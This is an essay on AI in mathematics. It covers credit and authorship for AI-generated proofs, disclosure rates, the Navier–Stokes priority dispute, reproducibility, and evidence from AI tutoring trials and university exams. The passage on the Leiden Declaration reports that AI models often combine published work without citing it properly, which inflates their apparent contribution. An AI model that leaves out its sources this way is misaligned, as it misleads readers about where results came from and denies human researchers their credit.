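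OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and the one on the unit distance conjecture lists "OpenAI" as the only author. When the blog Computational Complexity named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck objected that the result belonged to the whole company. Lance Fortnow, one of the blog's two writers, agreed in this case but expected harder cases to come. A company can take responsibility for mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew or repaired some of its October proofs. But when a paper names no people, a reader with a question about the proof doesn't know whom to ask, and an employee who had a good idea can't easily prove it to a future employer.

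Anthropic lists Claude as an author. It did so in May on a rival disproof of the unit distance conjecture, as a reader of Computational Complexity noticed. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic also credited a Claude model with its proof that VP and VNP are different. Listing Claude is more honest about where a proof came from. However, Claude is a series of models, so the "author" of a paper from May may be a different system from the author of one from November. Claude is also sold commercially, so citing a paper that lists it as an author advertises the product.

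Papers could avoid most of these problems by listing the roles separately, as film credits do. A paper would state which model found the proof, who chose the problem and who will answer questions. If nobody will, readers should know that too. OpenAI wrote in August that AI's new role in research raises questions that "cannot be answered by a technology company alone".

### How many papers disclose AI use?

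In April, 4% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for Epoch AI, found that the share had risen to 25% by August and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

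These numbers count disclosures, so some of the increase may come from authors being more open about what they were already doing. A paper without a statement might have involved no AI or a great deal of it. To see how authors in his own fields handled disclosure, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new arXiv paper in two subjects for a week in September and noted any AI statement. He also set out to politely remind some of the authors of their duty to report their methods (De Bie, 2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*).

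In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently make detailed disclosures of AI use mandatory. His own is a good model. He reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, to help with the bibliography, and to remind him of words when he could recall only their definitions. Authors can currently hide their use of AI by not mentioning it. A requirement wouldn't stop people from lying, but anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to make a false statement in writing.

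### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem but had not published their work when OpenAI announced its solution on September 8. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

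The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can hear that two mathematicians are close to a solution, and roughly what method they are using, without seeing any of their work. OpenAI could therefore be telling the truth about the unpublished work and the prompts even if a rumour helped it choose the problem or the method.

Such a rumour would be valuable. Damon Binder estimates that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million. If a company had 20 equally attractive problems, trying them all on this scale would cost $54 million. Learning which one was close to a solution would save most of that money, and learning which method was working could save more, because the agents wouldn't have to explore other methods.

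In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász separates competition from the duty to give credit and keep confidences. Mathematicians have always raced each other, and he thinks twice before telling anyone about his own unfinished projects. Some people steal ideas deliberately. Others forget a conversation and later "rediscover" the idea in good faith, which he compares to a model that has the conversation in its training data. (He doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes.)

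By this standard, OpenAI was free to start work after hearing a rumour, but not to use ideas shared in confidence or leave out the people who had them. The distinction seems right, although races have become much less fair. OpenAI's 10,000 agents needed 88 hours, so a lead that took two people months to build can disappear in that time.

OpenAI's records could probably settle much of the dispute. If the agents' first instructions named the method, a person chose it, and OpenAI could explain where that person got the idea. If the method first appeared partway through the search, the agents are more likely to have found it themselves. An outside mathematician could compare these records with dated drafts from Buckmaster and Alpöge without either side publishing anything. The stronger result that Buckmaster and Alpöge released in November shows they were serious competitors, but it doesn't show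 how far they had got by September. Both sides also have commercial interests, because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

Some of the credit belongs to the long research programme that made the result possible, rather than to either side. Quanta Magazine described that programme when it covered the controversy that week.

### Earlier work that AI papers leave out

The clearest case of missing credit is OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The committee that accepted the proof also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. This is stronger evidence than either side has offered about Navier–Stokes, because the experts had studied the proof and did not dispute its correctness.

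According to the Leiden Declaration, AI models often combine published work without citing it properly. The missing citations make AI's contribution look larger than it was and deprive readers of papers that might help them understand the proof. The declaration recommends that human authors search for the sources themselves and state in the paper if they can't find them all.

Human work may lose credit even if every AI paper cites its sources perfectly. In the essay *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger Bachman points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly, not the results behind those. Suppose an AI paper uses a postdoc's theorem and cites it. The next paper uses the AI paper's theorem and cites only the AI paper, though its proof still depends on the postdoc's work. This has always happened to old theorems, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes,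 which nobody cites. But now it could happen within months, while the postdoc is still looking for a job.

Lean's record of what each theorem uses could help a little in assigning credit. A program could follow that record back through any number of papers and list everyone whose theorems a proof depends on. But if a model borrows an idea or proves a known lemma again from scratch, the code has no link to the person who had the idea or proved the lemma first.

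### What outsiders can reproduce

The strongest results mostly came from models that the public can't use. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the results it released in October, and the 3SUM proof came from an internal Anthropic model. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026) reports Ochigame's complaint that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompts, training data or computing power behind its May result. OpenAI's October release omitted similar details.

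| What an outsider may want to know | What they would need | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | A complete Lean proof or a readable paper | Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and papers of uneven quality |
| Did a person supply the main idea? | The prompts | Prompts for ten proofs |
| Had the model already seen most of a solution? | The training data | Nothing |
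| Would the model succeed again? | The same model and enough computing power | Nothing |

Outsiders learn little by trying the problem with another model. If OpenAI's model had a 6% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 29% of the time, so 20 failures by a weaker public model are very weak evidence. Outsiders therefore can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of how its model found the proofs.

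People without access to an AI system can still check the theorems it proves. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) describes how volunteers certified the Riemann proof within a day. They didn't need to have access to Claude or trust Anthropic's account of how Claude found the proof.

The Leiden Declaration sets a higher standard, that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Readers can check the Riemann proof without either, but they may need a powerful AI model to understand so much code, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell the best ones.

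Access to AI is also unequal among mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach proposes that every paper include a "resources disclosure" listing what the author had to work with. In her own, she explains that her permanent position is not in the country where her family lives, so she holds a temporary one and supports herself on a competitive scholarship. She has no professional AI account. A hiring committee could use such disclosures to compare her papers fairly with those of someone who has an expensive subscription or a friend at OpenAI.

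Guo thinks authors should normally state publicly what the tools did, without advertising a particular product. That would keep brand names out of papers, but readers need to know which model the author used and how long it ran if they want to repeat the work or judge how much help the author had.

The declaration also calls for public computing infrastructure and for research laboratories independent of industry. Running the model on Navier–Stokes cost $2.7 million, which would pay for about 18 postdocs for a year, and a national science agency could afford that. The main obstacle is that a public laboratory would also need a model that good, and building one costs far more.

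For now, mathematicians depend on AI companies even when writing rules for them. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing cash, tools and computing power to the Simons Foundation's $15 million programme. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 031* that the companies are helping to pay for the standards meant to govern their own tools. The foundation runs the call for proposals, so the standards may still turn out well. But mathematicians who rely on OpenAI's computing power may hesitate to criticize its citations.

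Companies can also hire the people best able to judge their work. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI (Allison, 2026, *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*). He said he would work on safety, so OpenAI wasn't simply buying his approval, but it now has one fewer independent critic with his ability.

### The timing of the Riemann announcement

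Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on November 20, shortly after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Gibbons reports that the timing made some people suspect a commercial motive, which Alpöge denies. She considers it unusual that he didn't wait longer, whatever his reason.

The companies' financial interests gave people reason to be suspicious. According to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Anthropic was a $1 trillion company by November 28. If a famous proof raised its value by 1%, shareholders would gain $10 billion, or 10,000 times the Clay prize. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* notes that OpenAI announced its unit distance result on the day news organizations reported the company's plans to sell shares. In June, the Leiden Declaration had warned about companies that publicize results on "market timelines" before other mathematicians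 can evaluate them.

But if Anthropic wanted the proof to help it raise money, it should have announced the result before the sale. Buyers had already paid for their shares by November 20, so the news could not raise the price. It could still benefit employees and investors who planned to sell later.

Alpöge also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to shares. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP and VNP are different, within hours of each other. If OpenAI was also close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge could have lost the credit for the most famous result of the year by waiting even a week.

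It would help to know when the proof first passed Lean's check. If it passed only a day or two before November 20, Alpöge probably released it as soon as he could. If it had been ready for weeks, somebody chose the release date, and Anthropic could explain why.

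## Can AI that solves mathematics problems teach students mathematics?

AI can help students learn mathematics, but in careful trials the gains have been small and unreliable. Students who let a chatbot do their exercises can end up learning less than students without AI.

Mark Arsenault raised the question on December 5 in *AI can do the math for you* (The Star, 2026), which describes how a debate about when and how to use AI is unsettling university campuses. The year's results don't settle the question, because a proof succeeds if Lean's kernel accepts it, even if no reader learns anything from it, while a correct lesson still fails if the student learns nothing.

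### A correct solution can be a poor lesson

A teacher has to work out why a student made a mistake, choose a question that will expose it, and often hold back the answer. Suppose a student writes

$$(x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4.$$

A chatbot can easily show the correct expansion:

$$(x+2)(x+2) = x^2 + 2x + 2x + 4 = x^2 + 4x + 4.$$

Some students will learn from this, but others can copy it without seeing what was wrong with their own answer, and write $(x+5)^2 = x^2 + 25$ the next day.

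A teacher might instead ask what each side of the student's equation equals when $x = 1$. The left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the student discovers that the rule fails before being told the right one. The teacher has to pick the number carefully, because at $x = 0$ both sides equal 4 and the mistaken rule would seem to work. If the student is still stuck, the teacher can suggest drawing a square with sides of length $x + 2$ and cutting it into four pieces. Two of the pieces are rectangles of area $2x$, which together make up the missing $4x$.

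The same wrong answer can also have different causes. This student may have squared each term separately or doubled the 2 instead of squaring it, since both give 4. Asking for $(x+3)^2$ tells the two apart, because squaring each term gives $x^2 + 9$ and doubling gives $x^2 + 6$. A student who made a careless mistake will probably get it right this time.

Serraille (2026), a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who also volunteers with mathematics Olympiads, stresses in *Rethinking Maths education* how much students gain from examples and experiments. Serraille begins with Vladimir Arnold's remark that mathematics is the part of physics where experiments are cheap. Trying $x = 1$ is such an experiment, and a student who gets the general formula straight away has little reason to do it.

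In *Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7*, Kim (2026), a former teacher, describes a September test of how AI tutors respond to a mistake. Kim gave them the problem 2/3 + 3/4 and the answer 5/7, which comes from adding the numerators and denominators separately. Kim had seen this error hundreds of times in nine years of teaching and always began with "Show me how you got that." In seven attempts, no AI tutor asked how the student got the answer. A tutor could also have asked which is larger, 5/7 or 3/4. The larger is 3/4, so the student has added 2/3 to 3/4 and ended up with less than 3/4.

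Kim tried only one error, and a real student might have got more out of a longer conversation. But any current model can add two fractions, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain the missing question. A keynote speaker in the National Academies' *Mathematics Education in the Age of AI* blames the design of language models, saying they are made to "spoon-feed solutions". Most chatbots do that by default, but a company or a teacher can instruct a model to give hints instead, and researchers have tested whether this works.

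Teachers can also use AI before the lesson. Jeffrey Bush told Education Week (2025) about an instructor who asked a model which misconceptions students might have about a particular problem. This seems a safer use, because the teacher can throw out bad suggestions before any student sees them.

### What the trials found

Most research on AI in education can't show whether AI caused students to learn more or less. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published on November 10, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers. Only 52 of them, about 3%, met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect.

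The reviewers, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, had found 20 of these papers for an earlier edition in March. For the update they considered 868 newer papers, of which 201 reported randomized trials or studies with similar designs. A language model did the first screening, then people checked the 97 most promising papers and included 32. The model may have rejected some good studies before anyone saw them. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and more of them were about science and computing than mathematics, so the 52 papers contain less evidence about mathematics lessons in schools than a reader might expect.

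Walker and colleagues conclude that students seem to learn more when AI explains the material than when it does their assignments, although neither use reliably improves learning.

The best-known trial in mathematics followed nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (Bastani et al., 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). The students reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised it and then took an exam without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor with safeguards, or no AI.

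| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

A 17% drop would lower a class's exam average from 60 points to about 50. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but left them no better prepared than students who had practised alone. A good practice score is therefore poor evidence of learning if the student had help from AI.

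Both tools used GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than today's. The ordinary chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, while the tutor's instructions included the correct solutions as well as directions to give hints. Because the tools differed in both accuracy and teaching method, the trial can't show how much of the damage came from ready-made answers and how much from wrong ones. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school problems. That would help students who read its explanations carefully, but students could also copy its answers with less risk of error.

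A more recent study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of copying on an online mathematics platform used by American schools and colleges. Rismanchian and colleagues compared problems written entirely in words and symbols, which students could paste into a chatbot, with problems that relied on a graph, which were harder to enter. According to Walker and colleagues, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems after ChatGPT appeared. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests.

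This comparison rules out explanations that would affect both kinds of problem equally, such as school closures during the pandemic. But the researchers didn't observe students using chatbots, and something else about the text problems may have changed. The method will also be harder to repeat, since students can now photograph a graph and send it to a model. Rismanchian, whom FutureEd quotes, fears that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science.

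The results are better when students set out to learn. In two recent studies, American college students who used general chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. Walker and colleagues suggest that how students use AI may explain the contrast with the Turkish trial. This is plausible, but the evidence is still exploratory. Students who ask for explanations may be more interested in the subject and might have learned more anyway.

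### Tutors that make students slow down

The largest recent trial in mathematics found a small benefit. It involved more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who practised fractions on a computer, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. The researchers randomly gave some students ordinary practice software and others the same software with an AI tutor. Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly on a skill before moving on. Students learned slightly more when they had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule.

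The rule gives the most practice to the students who need it. If a student has a chance $p$ of answering each question correctly, and the answers are independent, the average number of questions needed to get three in a row is

$$\frac{1 - p^3}{p^3(1 - p)}.$$

A student who is right 90% of the time needs about four questions, and one who is right half the time needs 14. A student who learns while practising will need fewer. Because the AI tutor explains each mistake, students are also less likely to repeat it in the extra questions. But students practised for only one class period and took the follow-up test about a week later, so the trial can't show what a year of such practice would do.

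A tutor that holds back answers can still fail if students ignore it. Khanmigo, the AI assistant of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, asks students questions instead of giving them answers. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reported that a large study found that access to Khanmigo added nothing to the benefit of ordinary Khan Academy practice. Human tutors face reluctant students too, but closing a chat window is much easier than walking away from a person.

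The same design may also suit some students and not others. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study with tentative evidence that a little AI-supported mathematics practice may help struggling middle-school students, and another that found that an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) concluded that tools with teaching safeguards looked more promising than general chatbots. By November the evidence for this was weaker, because purpose-built tools had not always done better.

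Whether AI tutoring looks good depends on what it is compared with. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* found that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and mostly accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students, and researchers warn that the evidence for them is "lacking", according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026). Many of those students would otherwise have no tutor at all, so the finding that AI tutors are less effective than human ones isn't a decisive objection. The Khanmigo result is more worrying for the plan, because the government could buy cheap practice software instead.

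Summaries of the research give a much more favorable picture. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each combine the results of many studies of AI in education. All of them reported benefits, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Combining many weak studies doesn't remove a fault they share, such as testing students while they can still use the chatbot.

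The economist David Deming nevertheless became more hopeful after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, recalls that in January the few good studies clearly showed harm when students used AI without guidelines. Deming compares a student with a chatbot to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The student should keep access to the chatbot but arrange in advance not to use it as a shortcut. This is sensible advice for an adult, but a 12-year-old will usually need somebody else to set the limits.

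### School bans

In September the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so it leaves out high schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

One objection is that students will use AI at home. Math Misery?'s *AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026) predicts that any such policy will create "a black market of sorts". The post notes that students could already get answers from websites and tutors, and argues that teachers should focus on the difference between learning and "answer-getting".

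A ban on AI can still protect class time, when a teacher can see who is stuck. Homework is harder to protect, and if it counts towards a grade, honest students will do worse than those who copy from a chatbot. Schools could mostly avoid this by grading only supervised work and treating homework as practice. Some students would then skip it, but they would probably learn almost as much as those who now paste it into a chatbot.

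For young children, neither side has much evidence. Only five of the new studies of student tools in the Stanford review took place in American schools, and none of the evidence in the review shows lasting gains. Since even the best gains in mathematics so far are small, a district loses little by waiting a year or two. But a complete ban makes it harder to find out what works. The Tennessee trial needed thousands of middle-school students to use an AI tutor in class. Districts could allow supervised trials like this while banning general chatbots.

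### University courses and examinations

AI has done the most damage to take-home exams. Brenner, a Harvard professor, had given them for more than two decades in a demanding graduate course because he wanted students to have time for hard questions. When he realized that ChatGPT could take the exam, he chose to redesign the course rather than ban AI, according to Harvard University (2025). A return to timed exams would restore trust in the marks, but would also favour students who think quickly.

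Professors who test their assignments on free AI tools may underestimate the problem. In *AI-aware math teaching; also, the agents are coming* (Bruff), Lew Ludwig says the use of free tools is one reason some professors find AI bad at mathematics while others say it "will do all of undergraduate mathematics". He compares the free models to a three-speed bicycle from the 1960s and the paid ones to the time-travelling car in *Back to the Future*. An assignment that is too hard only for the free models works mainly against students who can't afford the paid ones.

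Etingof and Gerovitch expect problem solving to become less important as professional output but to remain essential as training. They want AI to give students hints, clarifying examples and problems that reveal what they haven't understood. They also recommend learning by discovery, as in V. B. Alekseev's book *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions*. Readers work through several hundred problems to reach a proof that no formula like the quadratic one solves every equation of degree five. The solutions are printed at the back, so students have always had to resist looking them up. Chatbots increase that temptation because they can also provide solutions to problems from books that don't print them.

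Etingof and Gerovitch would supplement supervised written tests with oral examinations to get better evidence of what students have learned. They don't aim for a perfect defence against cheating.

In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) proposes keeping the existing exams, courses and dissertation defences but adding to each some tasks that require judgment. An oral examiner can ask why a definition is natural, where the proof uses an assumption and what fails without that assumption.

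The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction starts by supposing that it equals a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms. Then $p^2 = 2q^2$, so $p^2$ is even and $p$ must be even too. Writing $p = 2r$ gives $q^2 = 2r^2$, so $q$ is also even, which contradicts the assumption that $p/q$ is in lowest terms. An examiner could ask why the same argument doesn't prove that the square root of 4, which is 2, is not a fraction. A student who understands the proof will look for the step that fails, which is the claim that $p$ must be divisible by 4 if $p^2$ is. For example, 36 is divisible by 4 but 6 isn't. A student who has only memorized the proof will find the question much harder.

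Oral exams take more time as classes grow. One instructor, Maclean, needs up to 20 hours to examine all his students, and says they find the exams stressful and don't like them, according to VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams*. At 20 minutes per student, 20 hours is enough for 60 students, while a first-year calculus course with 400 students would take more than 130 hours.

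AI could do some of this work. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Panos Ipeirotis uses a voice agent that asks students about their group project, follows up on their answers and gives clues when they get stuck. He grades the exams separately, also with the help of AI, and wants to pair an oral exam with every written assignment. Using AI would make oral exams affordable for large courses. But a student who takes one alone at home can get the answers from another AI system, so somebody would still have to supervise. Asking whether a student did their share of a project is also easier than judging a half-finished mathematical idea.

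If every conversation with a teacher becomes a test, students may stop admitting what they don't understand. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the training of mathematicians, warns that students need chances to ask questions and make mistakes without feeling that they are always being examined. It suggests two exercises that need no examiner. Students can explain a theorem to each other at a blackboard without notes, and invite difficult questions. They can also try to rebuild an argument alone a few days after AI helped them understand it. The second exercise is a small version of the Turkish trial, because it shows students what they can still do without AI.

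For graduate students, Etingof and Gerovitch would put less emphasis on early specialization and rapid publication, and more on seminars, reading groups and live explanation. A thesis would no longer have to contain the first proof of a theorem, because its originality could lie in a question, a method or a connection between known results. This would protect a student whose theorem an AI system proves a month before the thesis is due, but it would help that student get a job only if hiring committees also changed what they reward.

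They also describe how a small research group could use AI without letting it take over. The members first discuss a problem together while students take notes. The professor then asks an AI model to respond to the notes, and different students check different parts of its reply. Everyone contributes to and keeps revising a shared document. Thinking about the problem before seeing the model's answer should make it easier for members to notice a bad one. Walker and colleagues found some evidence that working alone first makes people less likely to trust AI too much, but studies disagree about how the timing of AI help affects learning.

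*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) urges departments to adopt policies against AI in student work as part of a wider resistance to AI in the profession. A department can enforce such a policy in a supervised exam but has little chance of doing so for a four-year thesis. Professors also disagree about whether departments should enforce one. For *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen people in one department and found them split.

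### Why learn to prove what a machine can prove?

New tools have made mathematical skills obsolete before. Few students still learn to extract square roots by hand, and hardly anyone misses it. Someone interviewed by The World (2026) in March sees AI as a continuation of this history. The interviewee said that a tool adds to what people can do and replaces some of the skills they used to need, and "I think that's okay."

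The best case for teaching less proof concerns students who will never become mathematicians. Most of them won't have to prove a theorem after their last exam, and if they do, a machine will be faster and more reliable. They might get more from practice in estimating, reading data and asking good questions. The National Academies keynote lists estimation and questioning among seven abilities beyond calculation that mathematics teaching should develop.

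The list also includes reasoning, though, and proof is where students practise it most strictly. Math Misery? makes a related point with $2^{0.58}$. Everyone leaves that calculation to a machine, which returns about 1.5, but the person using it has to know why they want the number. With a machine-made proof, the person has to know whether the theorem is the one they need and whether its assumptions hold in their case. The question about the square root of 4 trains this habit. It is less certain how far the habit carries over to arguments about politics or money, though mathematicians tend to assume that it does.

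Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, gives a different reason. He considers mathematics a human practice by definition, which can't survive unless people have the opportunity to study it. He therefore rejects the idea that truth is all that matters, which would allow society to divide its resources between people and machines by how much mathematical truth each produces, and might soon leave people with nothing. Someone who doesn't accept his definition can still accept that people who never study mathematics won't understand any, whatever the machines produce.

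Society may also need experts whom it can't train quickly. Etingof and Gerovitch compare them to a fire department, which a town pays for even when nothing is burning. They add that the skill lasts only if people keep using it. This argument justifies training a reserve of mathematicians but not teaching proofs to every child. Nobody can tell which 12-year-olds will join that reserve, so schools have to let many more children try proofs than will become mathematicians.

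Enjoyment is another reason to study mathematics. In Tes' *If AI solved one of maths’ hardest problems, why study maths?* (2026), Dan Abramson still finds the subject an alluring quest for knowledge after the Riemann proof. Arpan Sadhukhan reports in his essay for Proofs and Prompts that the papers he wrote with substantial help from AI brought him far less happiness than struggling with a problem for months. He thinks simply telling ambitious students to enjoy learning is inadequate, because many of them also want to discover something new and make a living.

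András Juhász, who calls it Luddism to keep AI out of research, distinguishes research from education in his essay for Proofs and Prompts. He would let machines solve any problem they can, but wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. These positions are compatible because research and homework serve different purposes. Even before AI, a student's proof that the square root of 2 is irrational gave the public nothing new. Teachers set such problems to train students, as the Fields medallists noted in September, and a machine's solution doesn't change that.
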